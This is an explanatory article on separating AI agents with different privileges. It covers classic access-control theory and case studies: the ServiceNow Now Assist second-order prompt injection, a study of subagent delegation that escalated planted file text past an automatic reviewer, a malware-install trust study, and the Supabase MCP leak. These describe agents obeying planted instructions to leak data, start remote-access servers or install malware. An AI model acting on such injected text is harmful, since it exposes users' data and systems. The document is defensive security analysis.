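# Isolating AI agents with different privileges: separate execution, credentials and memory

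## What it means to separate agents by privilege

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a database query, a mail client or a command line. The model itself takes in text and produces text, and the software around it runs a tool whenever the model's output contains a correctly formatted call. The agent's privileges determine which actions it can cause. They are its permissions to read a resource or cause an effect, such as changing a record or running a command.

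Organisations now run several agents side by side, with widely different privileges. A company might have a low-privilege help-desk assistant and a high-privilege operations agent. The assistant reads support tickets, searches the help pages and replies to customers. Anyone can file a ticket, so much of what it reads comes from strangers. The operations agent manages the company's accounts and servers, and can reset a password, close an account, restart a server or run a command on it. The two agents need to work together because some tickets require a password reset, which the assistant can't do.

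The risk comes from prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has placed in material it reads. A ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by a paragraph addressed to whatever software processes the queue. If the assistant follows that paragraph, a stranger can control what it does, and the damage depends on what the assistant can reach. With access only to tickets and replies, the stranger can read other people's tickets and send false answers. If the assistant also has a path to the operations agent's powers, the stranger can take control of the servers.

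Separating agents by privilege means removing that path, or narrowing it to a few requests the company has considered in advance. Most of the ideas come from the 1970s, when many users with no reason to trust one another shared a computer.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. Under one of them, least privilege, each program and each user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to audit after a misuse. In the running example, the assistant's database permission would cover the ticket table but not the account table.

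Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, concerns how to write such permissions down. The designer starts from no access and lists what to allow. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, and nobody notices. (Saltzer and Schroeder also use the phrase "separation of privilege", but for a lock that needs two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box. Privilege separation, described below, is a different thing.)

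Least privilege doesn't solve every problem, because the operations agent needs its powers. A program can have exactly the right privileges for its job and still use them for the wrong person. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission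 to write to the file and let it overwrite the bills.

The user had no permission to touch the billing file, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Refusing every file name in SYSX would block people who have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and a list of them would need a new entry every time somebody added one. He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

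Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user hands over a capability for the output file, and a user who has none for the billing file can't hand one over. Hardy was not a neutral judge of this remedy, because by then he worked for Key Logic, whose operating system was built on capabilities, but his diagnosis holds even if one rejects the remedy.

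A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party induces to misuse it. The operations agent fits this description because it has standing power over every account and acts on requests that began with somebody else. If the assistant passes on a ticket and the operations agent resets a password on its own authority, the ticket's author has borrowed that authority. This is delegation without the original requester's identity, and it gets worse where agents can recruit other agents, as in ServiceNow's Now Assist. Semgrep's blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that the web of agents "will proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities. This is a security vendor's prediction rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is the one Hardy described.

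### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Privilege separation means dividing a system into parts with different permissions that communicate through a narrow interface. The best-known example is OpenSSH, software for logging in to a remote computer over a network. Anyone can connect to its server before proving who they are. In the older design, the process that handled a connection ran as superuser, the Unix account with full control of the machine, for the whole session, even though only a few operations required it, such as creating a terminal or using the server's private key. A programming error anywhere in that process could give an attacker the same control.

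*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting a process into two. A privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child. The child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and restricts its view of the file system to an empty directory before it accepts data from the network. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request consisting of a length, a number for the type of request, and the data.

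The monitor checks the number against a table of the requests currently valid. At the start of a connection, the child may make two requests, each only once: one for the mathematical parameters of the key exchange, and one for a signature that proves the server's identity. After the key exchange, the child may ask only whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit a password or a public key for checking. If the child sends anything else, the monitor terminates.

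The content of the requests matters as much as their number. The child can get signatures made with the server's private key, but it never gets the key itself. To check a password, it sends the monitor what the client typed and learns whether the login succeeded. The monitor also remembers the user name it validated, so it doesn't have to trust the child to report later who is logging in. After a successful login, the old child exits and the monitor starts a new one with that user's ordinary permissions. Much of the session's state passes from the old child through the monitor to the new one, and only the new child unpacks it, so corrupted data in it can't harm the monitor.

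Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code, 67.70% of the total, that now run without privilege. That count includes outside libraries for encryption and compression. In OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share is 75%. The monitor has 900 lines. To separate privileges, they changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. A compressed login took 0.777 seconds with the separation and 0.775 without it, a difference within the measurement error.

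They estimate from the line counts that two thirds of future programming errors won't lead to privilege escalation. They call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly over the code. The better evidence is their review of five security holes in OpenSSH and its libraries, some of which were unknown when they built the separation. Each hole could have given an attacker superuser rights, but the flawed code now runs in the child, so the attacker gets only the child's permissions. One of the five was in the compression library, where an audit of OpenSSH's own source would not have found it. The developers evidently found the case convincing, since privilege separation is now mandatory according to OpenSSH's documentation.

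An attacker who controls the child process can still try to exhaust the machine's resources, or open local network connections and exploit other machines' trust in the server's address. He can also send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor, which is why Provos and colleagues want the monitor's interface to be small and carefully audited.

The help-desk assistant corresponds to the unprivileged child, since it handles whatever strangers send. The monitor is a short program that looks up a number in a table, and the wording of a request can't change that table. The operations agent can't fill this role because it is a language model, so wording can influence what it does. A company that wants the OpenSSH design for its agents needs an ordinary program between the two agents to do the monitor's checking.

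### Execution, credentials and memory

Two agents can share more than two Unix processes usually do. Separating them requires boundaries between their execution, credentials and memory, and a gap in any one boundary can make the other two ineffective.

An execution boundary limits what an agent's code can access. A process, a container (an isolated environment for running a program) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) enforces this limit from outside the model. Suppose our two agents have separate memories and separate keys, stored in different folders, but run on one server under the same user account. The assistant has a tool that runs small scripts to open attachments. A stranger who steers the assistant can use that tool to run a script that reads the operations agent's files, including its key, or alters its program.

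A credential is a key, token or password that proves an identity to a system and carries its permissions. In cloud computing it often belongs to an identity and access management (IAM) role, which is an identity with a list of permitted actions and resources. Suppose this time that each agent has its own virtual machine and memory, but the engineer who set them up gave both the same role because it was quick and everything worked. The stranger no longer needs the operations agent, because the assistant can change the servers directly from its own machine with its own tools. Telling the assistant to stick to tickets doesn't remove any of the role's permissions, and creating two roles with different names but the same permissions doesn't help either.

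Memory is the easiest boundary to forget. An assistant and an operations agent may run on separate machines with properly narrow roles but share a context store, which holds their conversation state and long-term memory, so that each can pick up the other's work. A stranger's ticket could then lead the assistant to save a note that a certain customer has standing approval for administrator access. A week later, when somebody may well have deleted the ticket, the operations agent could retrieve the note during another task and grant the access with its own valid role. This could happen without any code crossing between the machines or any key leaking.

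Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, a principle they call least common mechanism. Every shared mechanism, especially one with shared variables, is a potential path for information between users. For agents, the principle applies to the context store and to any cache, log file, document folder or search index that one agent can write to and another reads.

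### A definition that can fail

Isolation is strict if an attacker who takes over the low-privilege agent gains only that agent's own grants and whatever the declared interface to the stronger agent allows. This definition is weaker than Saltzer and Schroeder's complete isolation, in which no information or control can flow between compartments. Complete isolation is too strong for the help desk, where the assistant must have some way to get a password reset.

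Let G be everything the company has granted the assistant. Let I be every effect someone could produce by sending the interface permitted requests, in any number and order. Let R be everything an attacker who fully controls the assistant can read or cause. Isolation is strict when R ⊆ G ∪ I, that is, when everything in R is also in G or I.

Suppose the company puts a small program between its agents that accepts only one kind of request. The assistant supplies a ticket number. The program looks up which logged-in account filed the ticket and has the operations agent send a reset link to that account's address on file. If nobody was logged in when the ticket was filed, the program rejects the request.

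| Resource | Help-desk assistant | Operations agent | What a takeover of the assistant should yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read | No access | The contents of all tickets |
| Replies to customers | Write and send | No access | False replies in the company's name |
| Account records | No access | Read and change | Nothing directly |
| Servers | No access | Restart, run commands | Nothing |
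| Credential | Role for the ticket system | Role for accounts and servers | The ticket role only |
| Context store | Its own | Its own | The assistant's own notes |
| Reset requests | Submit a ticket number | Carry out | Unwanted reset links, sent to the accounts' owners |

To test this, an engineer takes the model's place and tries to reach every resource in the table using the assistant's machine, role and memory. Anything she obtains that the last column doesn't list is a failure, such as a readable file that belongs to the operations agent or a role that turns out to cover one server. The test assumes that an attacker has complete control of the assistant. Provos and colleagues made the same assumption about their unprivileged child process, allowing the attacker any system call the process could make. Because of this assumption, the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists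 prompt injection. It still holds if the company replaces the model, as long as the permissions, the interface and the shared resources stay the same.

The definition's weakness is that it accepts any declared interface, however permissive. Suppose the interface accepts any message in English and the operations agent acts on it. Then I includes everything that someone could persuade the operations agent to do, and the isolation is strict but gives no protection. A less extreme mistake is to let the assistant supply both the account name and the e-mail address for the reset link. A stranger who controls the assistant can then take over any customer's account, even though the machines, roles and memories are still separate. So before the test, the company has to write down each effect the interface allows and decide whether it would accept a stranger using all of them.

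### Secrets moving down and untrusted text moving up

Information can leak between the two agents in either direction, with different harms. Data that the operations agent has access to, such as a customer's home address or a server password, may reach the assistant, which may then reveal it to a stranger. A stranger's text may also pass through the assistant to the operations agent and affect what that agent does.

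Military computing addressed secrecy first. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, built a mathematical model of a computer whose programs and files have classifications, and defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information. Bell (1974), in the third volume of the same series, refined a rule called the *-property. If a program is reading one file and writing another, the file it writes must be at least as secret as the file it reads. Together with the rule that a program may read only what its clearance covers, this lets information move up in secrecy but never down, even when the program is untrusted.

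Those rules don't protect the operations agent from the assistant, because a stranger's ticket isn't secret and may flow upward freely. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, Biba (1977) reversed the rules to close this gap. Each program and file gets an integrity level based on how much damage its corruption could do. Biba distinguishes direct threats, where one program overwrites another's data, from indirect ones, where a program is harmed by using bad data that somebody else prepared. Prompt injection is an indirect threat, the kind Biba compares to poisoned food rather than a knife attack.

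Each program s has an integrity level il(s), and each file o has an integrity level il(o). Under Biba's strict integrity policy, s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). If s reads o₁ and then writes to o₂, the two rules give il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁), so the information ends up at the same level or a lower one. The same holds along any chain of programs and files, so untrusted text can never reach a more trusted file, provided the levels were assigned correctly.

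The policy's drawback is that it prevents a trusted program from reading a great many files. Biba considers two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can no longer modify anything above that level. Biba found this policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can disable itself by reading the wrong file and can recover only by starting afresh. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level, but it is responsible for checking what it reads. All three policies forbid a program from calling a more trusted one.

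Suppose the help desk's assistant has a low level for both secrecy and integrity, and the operations agent has a high level for both. The secrecy rules forbid any flow from the operations agent to the assistant, and strict integrity forbids any flow in the other direction. Together they isolate the two agents completely, so the help desk can't reset passwords. Any useful interface is therefore an exception to one of the policies, and something trustworthy has to handle it. Bell allowed exceptions to the *-property only if somebody had demonstrated that the exempt program wouldn't commit the kind of compromise the rule exists to prevent. It's much easier to imagine such a demonstration for the program that looks up ticket numbers than for a language model.

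The flow of untrusted text also matters to Hardy's confused deputy problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they describe as the first formal characterisation of freedom from confused deputy attacks, for programs in a simple language. They relate it to the standard notion of integrity in information flow. Confused deputy attacks and integrity violations both involve someone with little authority influencing an action that requires much more.

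Ordinary programs can often operate safely under Biba's ring policy because they can check what they read. For example, OpenSSH's monitor reads data from a child process that an attacker may control. The request type and the data are in separate fields, which the monitor's code handles differently, so it treats a password as data even if the password spells out a command.

A language model has no such separate fields. Its input is one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and it contains the operator's instructions, the ticket, the results of tool calls and any notes from memory. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight. These measures change how often the model follows a planted instruction, but they aren't a check that runs every time and always gives the same answer. A filter in front of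 the model can't simply block all instructions, because honest tickets are full of them, such as "Please reset my password." Whether the operations agent should act on that request depends on who wrote it, which can't be determined from the words alone. It is therefore important to keep provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from, somewhere the model can't rewrite it.

Biba's low-water mark describes an agent in this position fairly well. Once the operations agent has read a stranger's text, everything it does for the rest of the session is suspect. The remedy, which Biba found very inconvenient, is to take away the agent's powers for the session or restart it with an empty context. Restarting doesn't help if the agent uses a shared context store, because the new session can read the same text there. Research designs such as IsolateGPT and SEAgent enforce their separation outside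 the model for this reason.

The other remedy is to keep the stranger's text away from the operations agent and pass on only values that a program can check, like the ticket number in the example. This works well for password resets, which fit on a form. But if a ticket reports that the payroll page has been slow since Tuesday, and only for people in the Leeds office, the operations agent may need to read what the customer wrote to find the fault.

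## ServiceNow Now Assist, where one agent could recruit a stronger one

ServiceNow sells cloud software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI features, called Now Assist, include ready-made agents for jobs such as sorting tickets. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security tools for cloud software, published a test in which the text of an ordinary ticket led one of these agents to recruit a more powerful one. Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's research on such software, ran the test.

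The technique is called second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores instructions in a record, and an agent later reads them while working for somebody else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent.

### From one ticket to another

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incidents, which involves reading and summarising a ticket's fields. The other manages records, and can read, create and update tickets and other kinds of task. He also created a user account with very few permissions, which could file tickets but couldn't open anyone else's.

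From that account he filed a ticket whose description asked for the contents of a second ticket, which the account had no permission to read. The administrator then ran the categorising agent on the new ticket, and the agent read the description as part of its job. It couldn't carry out the planted request alone, so the platform brought in the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the new one. The low-privilege user owned the new ticket, so he could read them there.

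ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other trials, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and on a system with outgoing e-mail he could send the contents of records to an outside address.

This was a demonstration, and AppOmni gives no count of attempts or failures. MIT's AI Agent Index, which catalogues what developers disclose about their agents, lists it as risk research, not an incident.

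### How the agents found each other

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has joined them in a workflow. Two background components make this possible, and Costello writes that most administrators don't know they exist. The ReAct engine manages the flow of information between agents and assigns tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the orchestrator searches for the most suitable one, considering only discoverable agents on the team for the channel where the conversation began.

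Three defaults made the record-management agent eligible. The underlying language model has to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose at the time did. The agents have to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team. Each agent also has to have the "discoverable" setting on, and ServiceNow turned it on whenever a customer published an agent.

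As a result, publishing both agents to one channel was enough to let the categorising agent call the record-management agent, without anyone at the customer having to decide that it should. The interface between them was also the most permissive kind, because it carried any task described in ordinary language.

### Whose permissions applied

The access rule on the restricted ticket worked correctly. It blocked the low-privilege user when he tried to open the ticket himself, but allowed the record-management agent in because that agent was running with the administrator's permissions. Unless a customer changes the setting, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The September 2026 version of ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* calls this setting "dynamic user" and still lists it as the default.

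It's a sensible default against a low-privilege user who starts the conversation himself, because the agents then have only his permissions and the access rule stops them. It fails when one person starts the task and another person's text steers the agents. The Now Assist agents held only the administrator's permissions but took instructions from two people, whereas Hardy's compiler held two sets of permissions and couldn't determine which to use. Credentials that carry the requester's identity don't solve this by themselves, because the platform still has to determine who the requester is.

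Customers can instead give an agent an "AI user", an identity of its own with fixed roles. Narrow roles help because a categorising agent that can only read tickets is still limited to reading them when an administrator starts it. If the roles are wide, the agent will carry out powerful actions for people who couldn't perform them directly. ServiceNow presents this as the reason to use an AI user, and it puts the agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

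Another control, role masking, limits the roles an agent can inherit from the person who invokes it. ServiceNow's *Build your agent* (2026) describes it as an allow-list. A mask could have stopped the record-management agent from making somebody an administrator. It would have done less for the copied ticket, because that agent's job is to read and update tickets. The same guide warns that a custom tool written with GlideRecord, one of the platform's programming interfaces, bypasses the access rules on tables, and it recommends a secure variant that enforces them.

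### Intended behaviour and risky defaults

When Costello reported his findings, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". They disagree about whether the software should behave this way without being asked.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. Customers control every setting involved, agents that can help each other are a selling point, and the record-management agent did nothing that the administrator couldn't have done by hand. The behaviour is also intended, so it isn't a bug, but that doesn't settle whether the default is a good one. A default mostly affects customers who have never looked at the setting. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults, a new agent would be unavailable to other agents until somebody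 listed the ones that may call it. ServiceNow instead makes new agents available to other agents by default.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the issue, since its post advertises AgentGuard, a monitoring product that Costello built. He cites no customer survey to support his warning that companies which don't examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk." His argument about defaults doesn't depend on the product, though, because most of his remedies are settings that ServiceNow already provides.

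ServiceNow has tightened its controls on who can use an agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, announced that anyone building an agent must now specify who can discover and use it before saving it. On newly activated systems, nobody can invoke an agent until an administrator has written an access rule for it, although customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in. Neither change would have stopped Costello's attack, because both control who may invoke an agent, and the administrator in his attack was allowed to. ServiceNow warns that people often mistake these rules for limits on what the agent may do.

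### What the remedies leave open

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams, each containing only the agents needed for one task. The orchestrator searches only within a team, so the categorising agent would have found no agent that could copy the restricted ticket. This is the best of the remedies because ordinary software enforces it, regardless of how the model interprets the ticket.

Dividing agents into teams still leaves those within a team exposed to each other, as AppOmni acknowledges. If a company wants the category written into each ticket automatically, the team needs something that can update records, and a stranger's text can reach it. A tool that can only set the current ticket's category field would be much safer there than an agent that can update any record. Teams also need upkeep, because the default grouping applies again whenever somebody publishes another agent to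 the channel.

Shared memory within a conversation is another gap. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025), agents share short-term memory by default, so context persists between runs in a conversation. An administrator might ask for a summary of a ticket and then, in the same conversation, for a change to an account. If the context reaches the agent that makes the change, text a stranger wrote in the ticket could reach it too, even without agent discovery.

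The other main remedy is supervised execution, in which a person must approve each action before a tool performs it. AppOmni says these attacks work only when tools run fully autonomously, and it recommends supervising any tool that reads or changes records or sends e-mail. With supervision, the administrator in Costello's test would have seen a request to update a ticket. To stop the attack, she would have needed to notice that categorising a ticket shouldn't involve copying another ticket into it. She might well notice the first time, but an administrator who approves fifty ordinary updates a day may stop reading them. AppOmni doesn't measure how often people catch such a request.

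A single system-wide property, off by default, can also override supervision. If a customer turns it on, every agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those set to supervised.

Customers can also keep agents out of Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chat assistant, which then only answers questions. This blocks the attack through that channel, but customers can no longer use agents in the chat. Monitoring, which AppOmni sells, lets them keep using agents there and looks for ones whose actions don't fit the original task. It can shorten an attack, but the restricted text may already be in the attacker's ticket by the time an alert arrives.

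### How text gains rank when one agent passes it on

AppOmni showed that a handoff could carry a stranger's request to a stronger agent. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that write and run code on a developer's machine, and measured how a handoff affects the request.

The software around a coding agent's model is called a harness. It adds the markers that separate the parts of the model's input. System instructions come from the developer, user messages from the person at the keyboard, and tool results from files, web pages and programs. He and colleagues arrange these labels in three ranks, by the weight that developers train models to give them:

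tool < user < system

When a main agent delegates work to a subagent, the harness starts a new conversation and inserts the task as a user message, regardless of where the wording came from. A sentence in the task that the main agent found in a file therefore reaches the subagent with the same rank as a request from the human user. He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation, where "privilege" means the weight that a model gives to a piece of text. If P₀(c) is the privilege of text c when it first enters the system, and Pₖ(c) is its privilege after k handoffs, escalation has occurred when Pₖ(c) > P₀(c). This can happen even if the subagent has no permissions that the main agent lacks.

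In one example, OpenAI's Codex worked in a code repository controlled by an attacker. A file in it contained instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The main agent read the server's code, saw what it did and declined. When instructions in the file led it to delegate the job to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

They then repeated the example with automatic permission review, in which a second model checks proposed actions against the conversation. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The words it treated as approval had come from the file, not the user, but the harness had discarded the record of their source, so the reviewer could not tell the difference.

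The main experiment had 13 objectives, such as stealing a service's key, deleting a database and installing remote access. All the harmful code was in plain text that the model could read. For comparison, He and colleagues tried three earlier prompt injection methods, which leave the planted text at the rank of a tool result. They gave each method up to ten attempts at each objective. The table gives the results when the agents could act without review.

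| Coding agent | Model | Objectives reached by the best earlier method | Objectives reached by delegation | Success per attempt with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
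| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The last column is more informative than the one before it, in which an objective counted as reached if any one of the ten attempts worked. Claude Code resisted about two attempts in three, nearly always because the main agent didn't delegate the harmful task. When the main agent did delegate it, the text gained authority, and the subagent carried out the attack every time.

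Three of the six agents offer automatic review, which blocked every attempt using the earlier methods. Delegation still achieved all 13 objectives on each of the three, and its success rates per attempt hardly changed, at 37.1% for Claude Code, 100% for Codex and 59.1% for Qwen Code.

Text can also gain rank without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal or schedule a task, then deliver the stored text as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such routes, and attacks through each one achieved all 13 objectives. They also had agents install a custom subagent whose standing instructions came from the attacker, which gave those instructions the highest rank. When the harmful code was visible in the instructions, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, but never on Claude Code. When the code was in a separate file, the attack achieved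 every objective on every agent.

The experiment doesn't prove that the label alone made the difference. The text that induced delegation was worded differently from the earlier attacks, and He and colleagues adapted it for more suspicious models. A subagent also starts with a fresh conversation, so it may obey regardless of the label because it hasn't seen what made the main agent suspicious. The reviewer's response is better evidence that the label mattered, since the reviewer recognised the danger and gave the supposed approval as its reason. All the attacks also began in the same repository, which was for a small to-do application.

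He and colleagues don't test a fix. The obvious fix is to keep the original source attached to text as it passes between agents. In Now Assist, the platform could mark a task as derived from a ticket and let the recruited agent read only what both the administrator and the ticket's author may read. The agent could not then have read the restricted ticket. But administrators have good reasons to use agents on strangers' tickets, and fixing a fault often means reading records that the customer can't see. A strict version of the rule would block that work too, much as Biba's low-water mark disabled programs that had read a low-integrity file.

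### Whether models trust other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models will do for another agent what they refuse to do for a user. They gave 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, access to a terminal and tried to get each of them to install malware. The agent with the terminal received the request directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had found it in a document.

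Direct requests worked on 17 of the 18 models, requests in documents on 15, and requests from another agent on all 18. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

A model counted as vulnerable in these percentages if even one attempt succeeded across six versions of the malicious prompt, each run up to three times. Only Llama 4 resisted every direct prompt, so if these totals were the only evidence, just one model would support the claim that models refuse users but obey agents.

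Adding up the detailed tables for 18 models and six prompts (108 combinations) gives 80 successes for direct requests (74%), 63 for requests in documents (58%) and 88 for requests from another agent (81%). The handoff made the largest difference for some of the more resistant models. Claude 4 Opus installed the malware for two of the six direct prompts, one of the six in documents and five of the six that came through another agent. But a version of DeepSeek-R1 installed it for all six direct prompts and only four that came through another agent.

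It isn't clear that trust is the reason. The direct and document prompts surrounded the command with manipulative text, some of it in capitals and some with digits in place of letters. The first agent passed on only the bare command, so the second agent had fewer signs that something was wrong. The second agent's system prompt also stated that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. The experiment didn't isolate trust, which would require a human user to send the same bare command to an agent with the same system prompt. Either way, the first agent can make a suspicious request look ordinary, which is a practical problem for a company running several agents.

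These models are from 2025, and the later models that He and colleagues tested mostly resisted text they found in files. The attacks differ too much to compare the rates, but the weakness at the handoff appears in both studies.

Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models more limited tools. One tool was meant only to check whether another computer responds on the network. Direct requests and documents could still make the tool run the attacker's command, because it passed along extra text without checking it. The attack through a second agent failed with this tool because that agent kept only the computer's address. The same attack worked on all three models with a file-search tool that has an option for running other programs.

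They take this as a sign that constraining tools may reduce the risk. The network tool is a weak example, though, because it would have run the attacker's command if the second agent had passed it on. Only the model's interpretation of the request prevented this. A tool that accepts only addresses would have stopped the attack by all three routes.

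## Supabase, where a database tool held one powerful credential

Supabase hosts databases for people who build web applications, many of whom work alone with AI coding tools. In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed that a customer's message to a support desk could extract private data from such a database. Unlike in Now Assist, where the platform had connected a less privileged agent to a more privileged one, the only connection here was a table of support messages that a developer's coding assistant could also read.

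### A support message and a coding assistant

The demonstration used an invented support platform that stored messages from customers, sent through a web page, in its database. A developer had connected the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to the same database. One customer's message contained instructions for the assistant. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the assistant read the message, retrieved private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote it into a field that the customer could read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the attack and says that nobody had reported a real leak of this kind from a Supabase customer's database.

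Cursor reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes as a consistent way for agents to find and use outside tools, data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's software that calls them. Here the model wrote a database query as text, and the client sent it to the server. The server ran the query with its own credential and returned the rows. The client then added the rows, including any text a stranger had written in them, to the model's input.

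The support side had row-level security. An ordinary database permission covers a whole table, whereas row-level security adds a rule that the database checks for each row. For a table of tickets, the rule might be that the row's customer number must match the account making the query. Two customers can then send the same request for all tickets, and each gets only their own. Because the database enforces the rule, a mistake in the web page's code doesn't expose other customers' tickets.

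The coding assistant was exempt from these rules. *6th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's explanation that the assistant worked through `service_role`, an identity that bypasses all row-level security. A single MCP server supplied all three parts of what Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

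Supabase disputes the claim that MCP bypassed its protections, saying that row-level security remained in force and that the server was operating at a higher privilege. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database applied its rules to every identity subject to them, and `service_role` was exempt.

Tightening the rules on the support side would not have helped, because the attacker needed only to send a message and read the conversation, which any support channel has to allow. All the private data was read with the developer's credential. By the earlier definition of strict isolation, the support side's own grants were small, but the message table was also an undeclared interface to `service_role`, so an attacker could reach the whole database.

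### What Supabase changed

Some of Supabase's first defences were meant to influence the model. Its engineers wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands found in them, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough."

The company had also added three settings that ordinary software enforces. Read-only mode blocks queries that change data, so it would have stopped the assistant from writing the stolen data into the ticket. The assistant could still have read the data, and might have sent it out through another tool, such as one that opens web pages. Project scoping limits the server to one project, but the tickets and the private data were in the same project. Feature groups limit which tools the model can use, but the attack and the developer's legitimate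 request both needed only database queries.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. An agent that works on a development database with invented records has nothing private to leak. But Supabase admits that many of its users develop directly on their production databases. The advice also doesn't help with an operations agent whose job is to change real accounts. Supabase recommends keeping manual approval on for each tool call too, but warns that users will tire of it.

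In September 2025, Supabase planned access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and an MCP server that would use an application's existing row-level security policies. In June 2026, MCP.Directory's *Supabase MCP Server*, an independent guide, still told users to set up read-only mode and project scoping before connecting anything real. MCP Find, another directory, recommends signing in through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, rather than keeping a personal token in a configuration file. This removes a secret that somebody might publish by accident but doesn't by itself narrow what the server can read.

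Splitting the assistant in two is a more thorough fix. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a discussion thread about the demonstration, one commenter argued for one model that reads tickets, another that can query the database, and ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. They conceded that Cursor couldn't do this because it has only one context.

Tansive, an early-stage project, reworked the case with separate roles. Its DevOps role can read the secret tokens in the database but can't query tables that contain users' data. The agent with access to the secrets therefore can't receive a customer's text through the database, much as Biba's strict policy would require. This separation makes it harder to diagnose a customer's report that a connection to another service has stopped working, since the engineer may need both the complaint and the token.

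### Two agents behind one service account

In the demonstration, only the coding assistant used the powerful credential. Companies can increase the risk by giving several agents the same tool server. The server usually connects to the database through a service account, which identifies a program rather than a person.

Suppose the help desk's assistant and operations agent both use one MCP server, whose service account can read tickets and change customer accounts. If both agents send the server the same request to change a customer's e-mail address, both queries reach the database under the service account's name, so no rule in the database can allow one and refuse the other.

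The company could have the MCP server check which agent is calling. That's better than nothing, but every tool on the server then has to make the check correctly, and the database can't catch a mistake. Sharing one credential also makes an incident harder to investigate. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that when an agent borrows a shared administrator account, the log shows that account instead of the person who made the request.

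The same confusion can arise when many people can talk to a single agent. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) reports that the most common failure was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Several agents held an individual user's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague with no access to that person's files could ask the agent for them, and the file system would record a legitimate request from the owner.

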